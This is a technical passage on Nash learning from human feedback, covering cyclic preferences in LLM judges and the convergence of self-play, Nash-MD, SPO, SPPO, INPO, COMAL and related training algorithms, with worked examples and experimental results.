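| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | long answers | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | long answers | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | long answers | 15.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | four judges | summaries, stable verdicts only | 0–1.7% |

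The rates aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues leave out some triples, such as those in which the second answer wins both its comparisons. Zarei and colleagues count only triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. In the worst cases, this left 117 to 161 of 800 triples, probably the easier ones. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a triple as circular if the judge prefers a to b and b to c but calls a and c equal.

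GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is close to the 25% that coin flips would give, and on more than 96% of instructions at least one of its three verdicts depended on the order in which it saw the answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models that wrote the answers were about equally good. Averaging over both orders gave it 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing the order at random. But some cycles remained even where all its verdicts were the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the only cause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

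Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. This is stronger evidence against cycles in leaderboards than in NLHF, which compares answers to one prompt at a time.

Repeating the comparisons doesn't remove the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which a judge can violate without producing a majority cycle. The violations were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the prompt were fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often fitted better, much as the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla combine three rankings.

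### Human disagreement or the judge's errors

The variety of rankings within a judge is a poor guide to the variety among people. Chawla and colleagues suggest that these rankings reflect the many people whose writing and feedback went into a model's training, in which case a judge's cycles might carry some human disagreement into the equilibrium. But in their results, Qwen 2.5 14B's comparisons of city populations needed about three rankings, although cities have only one correct order. On the moral dilemmas, human choices needed about 2.6 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed one and GPT-OSS 20B needed 3.9.

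An equilibrium treats both kinds of cycle alike. Suppose everyone ranks a over b over c, but the judge's verdicts form a cycle with equal margins. The policy will give each answer a third of the time, and the variety in its answers will come entirely from the judge. A judge can also miss real disagreement. If Ana, Bob and Carla disagree but the judge ranks red over blue over green for all three, the policy will always answer "red".

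Averaging both orders doesn't remove errors that stay the same when the answers swap places. One such error is a preference for length, which is perfectly antisymmetric. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, their judges chose the longer summary in 74% of decided pairs. *DIAL* (2026) therefore estimates order effects separately from how well judges match human preferences, using a limited number of human comparisons for the latter.

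A preference model trained on human comparisons is at least trained to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, whereas a prompted judge is not. With either, when the model predicts a clear cycle among three answers, a developer can check it by asking people to compare the same answers in pairs.

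## Training a policy towards the equilibrium

A language model has too many possible answers for linear programming to find the maximal lottery, so NLHF improves the policy in small steps. The policy and an opponent each answer a prompt, the preference model compares the two answers, and training makes the policy's winning answers more likely. If the opponent is the policy itself, cyclic preferences can cause training to circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

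Two papers from the winter of 2023–24 dealt with this in different ways. Munos and colleagues changed the opponent, in an algorithm called Nash-MD, and proved that the final policy converges. Swamy and colleagues kept self-play, in an algorithm called self-play preference optimization (SPO), and proved that the average of all the policies during training converges. (Wu and colleagues' method has the same full name but goes by SPPO.)

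### Why self-play circles the equilibrium

Suppose answer a always beats b, b always beats c, c always beats a, and every answer ties with itself. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. In self-play, a standard update called multiplicative weights raises the probability of answers that do well against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)}{\sum_z \pi_t(z)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(z \succ \pi_t)\big)}$$

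P(y ≻ π_t) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the current policy, and η is the step size. This table shows one update with η = 1.

| Answer | Current probability | Win rate against the policy | Probability × exp(win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 55% | 0.867 | 0.523 |
| b | 0.300 | 35% | 0.426 | 0.257 |
| c | 0.200 | 60% | 0.364 | 0.220 |

The policy already gives a too often, yet the update makes a more likely, because a beats b and the policy gives b more often than c. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy, which measures how far the policy is from its target, rises from 0.070 to 0.075. More updates make things worse:

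| Updates | a | b | c | Distance from equilibrium | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.185 | 0.225 | 0.589 | 0.136 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.295 | 0.605 | 0.100 | 0.242 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.577 | 0.054 | 0.369 | 0.390 | 76% |

The model's most frequent response changes from a to c, then to b, then back to a. If a developer stops training after 20 updates, the model gives b 60% of the time, compared with only 5% after 30 updates, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

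This happens whenever the equilibrium π* is interior, meaning that it gives every answer some probability. Subtracting ½ from every win rate leaves the update unchanged, and the normalising constant becomes

$$Z_t = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12]\big)$$

The distance from the equilibrium then changes by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\,[P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12] = \log Z_t$$

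The bracket is zero because an interior equilibrium ties with every answer, and therefore with any policy. A policy also ties with itself, so the exponent in Z_t averages to zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z_t is at least 1 and its logarithm can't be negative. The distance stays the same only if every answer the policy gives has a win rate of one half. In the first update above, Z_t is about 1.005.

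Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, used this argument to prove that play moves towards the boundary, where some answer has probability zero. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a similar result and extended it to decreasing step sizes and to other update rules, including gradient descent. With infinitely small steps, play neither approaches the equilibrium nor drifts away. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With finite steps, each update adds an outward error roughly proportional to η². Halving the step size cuts this error to about a quarter but doubles the number of updates in a turn around the equilibrium, so the drift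 per turn falls only by about half.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that players who learn from sampled results instead of exact win rates also drift towards strategies close to the boundary.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is on the boundary, and self-play approaches it. The failure therefore affects the cyclic cases that motivated NLHF.

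### Averaging the policies

Although the policies circle, their average can approach the equilibrium. In the example, one full circle takes about 24 updates. The average of the first 24 policies gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33, and no rival wins more than 52% of comparisons against this average.

To see why, compare the policy's results with those of the single answer that would have done best over the whole of training. The difference between their total payoffs over T rounds is called the regret, Reg(T). In self-play the policy always wins exactly half its comparisons, so if π̄ is the average policy,

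$$\max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi) = \max_y \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) = \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the best rival's advantage over the average shrinks to zero. Algorithms with this property are called no-regret algorithms. Freund and Schapire proved such a guarantee for multiplicative weights in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

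Cheung points out that the step size in the classic proof depends on the planned length of training. With a fixed step size, the proof shows only that the regret per round falls to about the size of the step. Lazarsfeld (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a stronger result for a class of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, where gradient descent with a fixed step size has sublinear regret.

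Using the average policy means storing every past policy and choosing one at random to answer each prompt. That is easy with three answers but takes a lot of storage when each policy is a language model with billions of parameters. Averaging the parameters would require only one model, but that model generally wouldn't match the average policy, because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters. Developers therefore want the final policy itself to approach the equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence.

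### The regularised equilibrium

Munos and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by adding a KL penalty to the game. Each player pays for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here τ does the same job as β in standard RLHF. At the equilibrium of this game, the regularised equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to itself, which gives

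$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)/\tau\big)$$

This resembles the optimal policy in RLHF, with the answer's win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an equilibrium from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

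The equilibrium is unique. Suppose that two policies, π₁ and π₂, both satisfied the formula. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other, and averaging the difference under π₁ and then under π₂ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1) = \frac1\tau\Big[\underbrace{P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2)}_{=\,1} - \underbrace{\big(P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1)\big)}_{=\,1}\Big] = 0$$

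Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are the same. The proof works only if the preference model is antisymmetric.

The penalty also changes the equilibrium that the policy is trained towards. This table shows the regularised equilibrium for the same cycle when the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Penalty weight τ | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
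|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.262 | 0.228 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.277 | 0.347 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.327 | 0.337 | 50.4% |

At τ = 1 the proportions come mostly from the reference policy, and at τ = 0.01 they come almost entirely from the preferences. Whether a penalty is small depends on how strong the preferences are. The margins in Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle are a third as large as here, so τ would also have to be a third as large to give the same mixtures.

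The penalty also makes the policy sometimes give the minority's answer when the majority is narrow. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference policy gives both equally often, the regularised equilibrium gives the majority's answer 78% of the time at τ = 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' experiment. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy would give that answer every time. With a 60–40 split, the minority's answer almost disappears even with the penalty.

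How much a rival can gain also has a limit. A rival that always gives answer y wins at most

$$\tfrac12 + \tau \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

of its comparisons against the regularised equilibrium. If τ is 0.008 and the reference policy gives y once in a thousand times, the limit is 55.5%. For answers with probabilities below about 10⁻²⁷, which is common for long texts, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A policy at the regularised equilibrium can therefore lose badly to answers that people like but the reference policy almost never gives.

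### How Nash-MD works

The "MD" in Nash-MD stands for mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes multiplicative weights. Instead of playing against the current policy, Nash-MD plays against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$$

This amounts to taking a weighted average of the log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The update starts from this mixture and favours the answers that beat it:

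$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta_t\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

This example uses the earlier starting policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an equal mixture as the reference policy, τ = 0.1 and a step size of 1. The opponent is then (0.483, 0.305, 0.212), and the new policy is (0.504, 0.265, 0.231). The distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.061, whereas ordinary self-play raised it to 0.075.

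Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2$$

An update removes a fraction η_tτ of the remaining distance but can add an error of up to 2η_t². Large steps make fast progress at first, but their errors then keep the policy away from the equilibrium, so the step size has to shrink. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T updates satisfies

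$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

This bound applies to the final policy, so the developer doesn't need to store earlier ones. With this schedule, the first opponent is the reference policy. Its weight in the mixture then falls to two thirds, a half, and eventually towards zero, so training ends close to self-play.

The shrinking step matters in practice as well as in the proof. If τ is 0.01 in the three-answer example, a fixed step size of 1 still moves the policy away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the policy moves towards it only if the step size is below about 0.24.

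The bound is also loose when the penalty is small. At τ = 0.008, it equals 125,000/(T + 1). After 10,000 updates, the number in Munos and colleagues' experiment, it guarantees only that the distance is below 12.5. By comparison, the distance in the self-play example was still under 0.4 after 30 updates in the wrong direction.

It's less clear how much Nash-MD gains from changing the opponent. Self-play with the same KL penalty reduces the distance in the three-answer example to 0.062, almost as far as Nash-MD does. Munos and colleagues don't expect penalised self-play to have last-iterate convergence, but they cite a 2024 proof by Shani and co-authors that the same update rule does converge. The speed in that proof depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy, which is minuscule for a language model, while Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on it. Changing the opponent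 therefore gives a better guarantee, but the penalty seems to be the main reason the circling stops.

*NashDreamer* (2026), which applies related methods to games with hidden information, likewise describes regularisation towards a reference policy as the successful remedy for cycling. It describes an algorithm that periodically resets the reference policy to the current one. The resets remove the bias that a fixed reference policy causes, so the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game.

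### Nash-MD for language models

The update above changes the probability of every possible answer, which is impossible for a language model. Munos and colleagues therefore use a policy-gradient version, which estimates from samples how to change the model's parameters θ. For each prompt x, the current policy generates an answer y and the mixture generates an answer y′. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

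$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big[\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The update makes y more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting ½ makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. A developer with annotators could also replace the preference model's output with one person's choice, recorded as 1 or 0, which would avoid the model's errors.

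The mixture can't generate whole answers directly, because rescaling its probabilities would require adding them up over every possible text. Munos and colleagues instead generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, averaging the two models' scores for every possible next token and sampling from the result. This gives a different distribution over whole answers from the one in the theorem, and they leave the effect of the difference to future work.

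The policy-gradient version departs from the theory in other ways too. It takes one gradient step instead of solving for the best new policy, as Nash-MD does. It also keeps λ, the reference policy's weight in the mixture, fixed during training, whereas in the theorem it shrinks. At λ = 0 the method is self-play with a KL penalty. At λ = 1 it trains a best response to the reference policy, and another policy may beat that response. For instance, if the reference policy mostly gives a, the best response is c, which b beats. The proof therefore supports the algorithm's design but not the results of any particular training run.

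Munos and colleagues also tried a variant called Nash-EMA, whose opponent uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters. They acknowledge that this average only approximates a mixture of past policies.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. All the policies started from the same model, which had been trained on example summaries and also served as the reference policy. The researchers trained each policy for 10,000 steps, using the preference model from the previous section for the NLHF policies and a reward model of the same size for the RLHF policy. To compare each pair of policies, they had a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, choose the better summary in each of 2,000 pairs.

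| Policy | λ | Against the starting model | Against self-play | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | – | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| Best response | 1 | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

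The policy with λ = 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment, including all the Nash-EMA versions. Win rates against the starting model would not have shown this, since most of the policies beat it about 98% of the time.

The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points, but the results at λ = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 fall and rise again by more than that. Training runs probably differ by several points for reasons unrelated to λ, so luck may explain some of the best setting's lead. In the full results, RLHF also beat self-play, self-play beat a Nash-EMA policy, and that policy beat RLHF, each by about 51% to 49%. With margins that small, this cycle is probably noise.

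Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that NLHF can work on a language model, and they warn against reading it as a contest between NLHF and RLHF. The two methods learned from different preference models, so differences in the quality of those models could account for the results. The researchers also chose the penalty weights separately, 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for NLHF, and did not try to find the best settings for each method.

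The results also depend on the judge. On the penalised preference P_τ, computed with the preference model used in training, self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF, and Nash-MD with λ = 0.125 scored 76.9%. With PaLM 2 as judge, self-play's lead disappeared and Nash-MD's shrank. The RLHF policy was never trained on P_τ, which also includes the KL penalties, so a drop in both leads was likely. Even so, some of the apparent gain may come from fitting one particular preference model.

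Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy did badly because it exploited errors in the preference model, but it is more likely that training lost its signal. The policy was trained to maximise P_τ against the starting model, so if it had merely exploited the preference model, it should have scored highest on that measure. It scored only 93.3%, compared with 98.6% for Nash-MD with λ = 0.125. Once nearly every summary beats the starting model's, the preference model gives them all similar scores, and the policy has little left to learn from.

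The experiment measured only win rates. It didn't measure how varied the summaries were or whether people's preferences between them contained any cycles.

### SPO replaces two players with one

Earlier methods for finding a maximal lottery often trained two policies against each other, which requires keeping two models in memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy is enough to find a maximal lottery.

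Suppose two players start with the same policy π and use the same update rule. Player 1's average gain from answer y is the margin M(y, π). Player 2's is −M(π, y), which equals M(y, π) by antisymmetry. Both players therefore make the same update, and their policies stay equal in every round. The developer can train just one of them and get the same result. If the update rule involves chance, the proof gives both players the same random draws.

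Swamy and colleagues then show that if a no-regret algorithm plays against itself for T rounds, its average policy approximates a maximal lottery with error at most 2Reg(T)/T. The error is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, with payoffs measured as margins. For multiplicative weights with a suitable step size, the error is at most 8√(log N/T), where N is the number of possible answers. This bound holds for any pattern of preferences, but it is too weak to be of much use for language models. If answers are 500 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 37 million updates, each using exact win rates.

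Convergence is faster if one policy beats every other by a margin of at least Δ, and no other two policies differ by more than Δ. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. A developer who uses SPO when there is no cycle therefore need not accept slower convergence in exchange for the ability to handle cycles.

These results, unlike Nash-MD's theorem, concern the average policy. Swamy and colleagues note that a developer who wants the final policy to converge could use an "optimistic" update rule, which anticipates the opponent's next move. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, later proved that such a rule reaches the equilibrium without a KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. Language models will rarely meet that condition, because many of their possible answers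 are nonsense that loses to any sensible answer.

### Rewarding each sample by its win rate

In practice, SPO turns comparisons into rewards. For each prompt, the policy generates k answers, and each answer's reward is its average margin over the others:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} M(y_i, y_j)$$

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on these rewards. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model, but still needs people or a preference model to make the comparisons.

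The reward for an answer depends on the other answers the policy is currently giving. In the three-answer cycle, b earns +1 in a batch with three copies of c and −1 in a batch with three copies of a. Because the rewards change with the policy, SPO can represent a cycle that no fixed set of scores can.

When there are no prompts, as in the control tasks below, SPO reduces the number of comparisons by keeping a queue of recent attempts and rewarding each new attempt according to how it compares with those in the queue. This doesn't work for language models, because a comparison needs two answers to the same prompt.

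The practical version also returns the policy that does best on validation data, rather than the average policy in the theorem. With cyclic preferences, the returned policy could be one point on the circle, so which policy looks best would depend on the opponents used for validation.

### SPO's experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a small choice problem and on simulated robots, but not on language models. All the preferences came from formulas. The baseline trained a reward model and kept updating it as the policy changed, which makes it a stronger baseline than a reward model trained once. When the researchers froze the reward model partway through training, the baseline's results got worse.

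The choice problem had three options and three groups of people. Each group preferred one option to another and was otherwise indifferent, and together these preferences formed a cycle. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability equal to the share of the population with no opinion about it. For example, if half the population cares only about options 2 and 3, option 1 gets half the probability. SPO matched the maximal lottery almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while the reward-model method usually ended up choosing a single option. These results are averaged over all 50 million training steps, so they fit the theorem about average policies but don't show that the final policy was the right mixture.

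The other cyclic task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preferences compared where two runs ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice in front of it, and runs farther from the centre did better, up to a distance of 10. No direction is best, since each loses to the next. Swamy and colleagues couldn't calculate the exact maximal lottery, but by symmetry it should spread runs evenly over all directions.

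Over the course of training, the robot's end points traced out a circle of radius 10 in all ten runs, which matches the maximal lottery on average. But the robot repeatedly moved round the circle as training went on, so a policy saved at any one moment would mostly walk one way. The task shows that self-play can circle an equilibrium and still match it on average.

The remaining tasks had no cycles. When the preferred run was always the one with the higher true score, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method, and used 1 million comparisons instead of 2.5 million. In another task, the robot had to score as highly as possible while keeping its score in the last quarter of the run below a limit. SPO consistently learned to score highly early and then keep its score down, but the reward-model method often didn't. Its reward model scored each moment separately, with no information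 about earlier moments, so it was poorly suited to a rule about part of a run.

SPO did less well when the researchers flipped some of the preferences at random. It matched the reward-model method in some environments and was noticeably worse in others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out some of the errors, whereas SPO used each noisy comparison directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap. Human labels contain a lot of this noise, so a developer who fine-tunes a language model with SPO would probably want a preference model.

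## Making equilibrium training converge in large language models

Nash-MD's convergence proof covers the final policy, but only for a game with a KL penalty. SPO's proof covers only the average of all the policies. Since 2024, researchers have proposed at least six successors. Some reduce the computation each update needs, others bring the final policy to the equilibrium, and one samples answers that training would otherwise never try. Most score higher on chat benchmarks than ordinary preference fine-tuning. But in several of the experiments, the judge that supplied the training preferences could not produce a cycle, so those gains must come from something other than handling cyclic preferences.

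### Turning the update into a regression

The multiplicative weights update includes a normalising constant that sums over every possible text. SPPO avoids computing it. Wu and colleagues take logarithms of the update, which gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big] - \log Z_t$$

where Z_t is the constant from the previous section, with win rates measured from one half. The left side is the change in an answer's log-probability, which a language model can compute. SPPO drops log Z_t and fits the rest by least squares, on answers sampled from the current policy:

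$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big[\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the previous section's first self-play update, the win rates were 55%, 35% and 60%, so with η = 1 the targets are +0.05, −0.15 and +0.10. The exact changes are each 0.005 lower, so dropping the constant makes little difference.

SPPO's approximation of the normalizing factor matters a lot when the step size η is large, and Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1,000. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often and people prefer the first by 60 to 40. SPPO's targets for the changes in log-probability are then +50 and −50, but the first answer's probability can at most double, which raises its log-probability by only 0.69. The loss still pushes in the right direction, and a short round of training probably stops long before either target, but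 the result is not the update that the proof assumes. The proof covers the average policy over T rounds, whose remaining weakness shrinks like 1/√T if η is also of order 1/√T, while the experiments ran for three rounds.

The usual alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on compared pairs, under the Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a squared loss, act only on the gap between two answers' log-probabilities. Training can widen that gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's log-probability falls further. SPPO gives each answer its own target, which raises the winner's probability.

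Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2024, gets rid of the constant by subtraction. It starts from self-play with a KL penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

Write f(y) for log π(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) − ητ log π_ref(y). For the exact update, f(y) − f(y′) equals η times the difference between the two answers' win rates. INPO doesn't even need to estimate those win rates. It samples two answers from the current policy, asks which is better, and minimises

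$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(y_w) - f(y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

This has the same minimum because both answers come from π_t, so one label per pair is enough to give an unbiased sample of how each answer does against the policy.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, prove that this update brings the final policy to the regularised equilibrium if η is at most τ/(τ² + ½):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{k+1}) \le \big(1-\tfrac{\eta\tau}{2}\big)^k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

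At τ = 0.008, the theorem allows a step of at most about 0.016, and cutting the distance tenfold takes about 36,000 exact updates. Steps used in practice are much larger. The best INPO run on Llama-3 in the same paper used a step size of 500 with τ at about 0.0007, where the theorem allows a step of at most about 0.0013.

### Bringing the final policy to the equilibrium

INPO's final policy converges, but to the regularised equilibrium, which can lose to answers that the reference policy rarely gives. COMAL (convergent meta alignment algorithm) removes this dependence by moving the reference policy. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each new policy satisfies

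$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})/\tau\big)$$

This looks like the self-play update, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. That difference stops the circling. Repeating the previous section's calculation for an equilibrium π* of the game without a penalty gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t) - \tfrac1\tau\big[P(\pi^* \succ \pi_{t+1}) - \tfrac12\big]$$

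An equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons, so the bracket is never negative, and the distance falls by at least the divergence between successive policies. The same calculation for self-play gave an increase in the distance.

For the previous section's three-answer cycle and starting policy, with τ = 0.1, the best rival's win rate falls from 60% to 55% after one round, 51.4% after two and 50.4% after three. With a fixed reference policy, it would stay at 55%.

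Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's final policy converges to an exact equilibrium, for any τ, provided that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the initial policy can give. As with Chen and Zhou's result, language models will rarely meet the condition on the equilibrium. COMAL needs to solve each penalised game only approximately. Liu and colleagues also compared it with other methods on a three-answer cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium, while SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO spiralled away from it and INPO settled at a different point.

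Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), from Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, approximates the same look-ahead with two cheap steps. The first is a trial step that computes π_{t+½} by the penalised self-play update. The second goes back to π_t and repeats the update, using win rates against the trial policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big)$$

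From the same starting policy, with η = 1 and no penalty, one such update lowers the distance to the equilibrium from 0.070 to 0.066, whereas ordinary self-play raises it to 0.075.

With exact updates, the final policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. Noisy win rates add a fixed error but don't slow the convergence. With a uniform reference policy and a small enough τ, the final policy comes within any chosen error ε of the unpenalised equilibrium after on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

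EGPO's step size must be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1) for N possible answers. With only 1,000 answers and τ = 0.008, cutting the distance to the equilibrium tenfold would take about 576,000 updates. EGPO also requires pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. However, each step is a single gradient step on an IPO-style loss, so EGPO avoids the error from solving an inner problem only partially.

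Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the fixed reference policy and add a second, moving one. Each round solves the game

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{\tau}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) + \tfrac{\tau}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_k)$$

where π_k is the previous round's policy. A small s makes each round easier to solve but slows progress between rounds. If each solution has an error of at most ε, measured by how far its gradient is from that of an exact solution, then

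$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_k) \le (1+\tfrac{s}{2})^{-k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\tau^2}$$

The target is again the regularised equilibrium, and the guarantee applies to the final policy. At τ = 0.008, the last term is 31,250 times ε, so the inner solutions must be very accurate.

The paper's main advance is to analyze gradient steps on a policy's parameters, computed from sampled comparisons, whereas the other proofs mostly assume exact changes to each answer's probability. The final policy still converges with high probability, under conditions on how the parameters control the policy. Those conditions hold when every answer has its own parameter, but a language model might not meet them. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's policy with one whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters.

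### Answers that training never samples

Even an update that converges in theory can fail in practice because it learns only from answers the policy produces. Suppose people prefer a new answer to the usual one by 75 to 25. At the regularised equilibrium, the odds of the new answer are its odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, that factor is about 72 billion. So if the reference policy gives the new answer once in ten billion samples, the equilibrium policy gives it 88% of the time. But if a training run starts from the reference policy and draws a million samples, those samples will almost certainly not include the new answer.

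Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a lower bound of this kind for INPO. They construct a game in which INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium throughout training, with probability at least 1 − δ, unless the number of samples exceeds roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{4}\,e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

At τ = 0.01 and δ = ½, that is about 9 billion samples. This worst-case bound does not depend on preferences being cyclic. Xie and co-authors had already found the same weakness in online DPO, where preferences follow Bradley–Terry scores.

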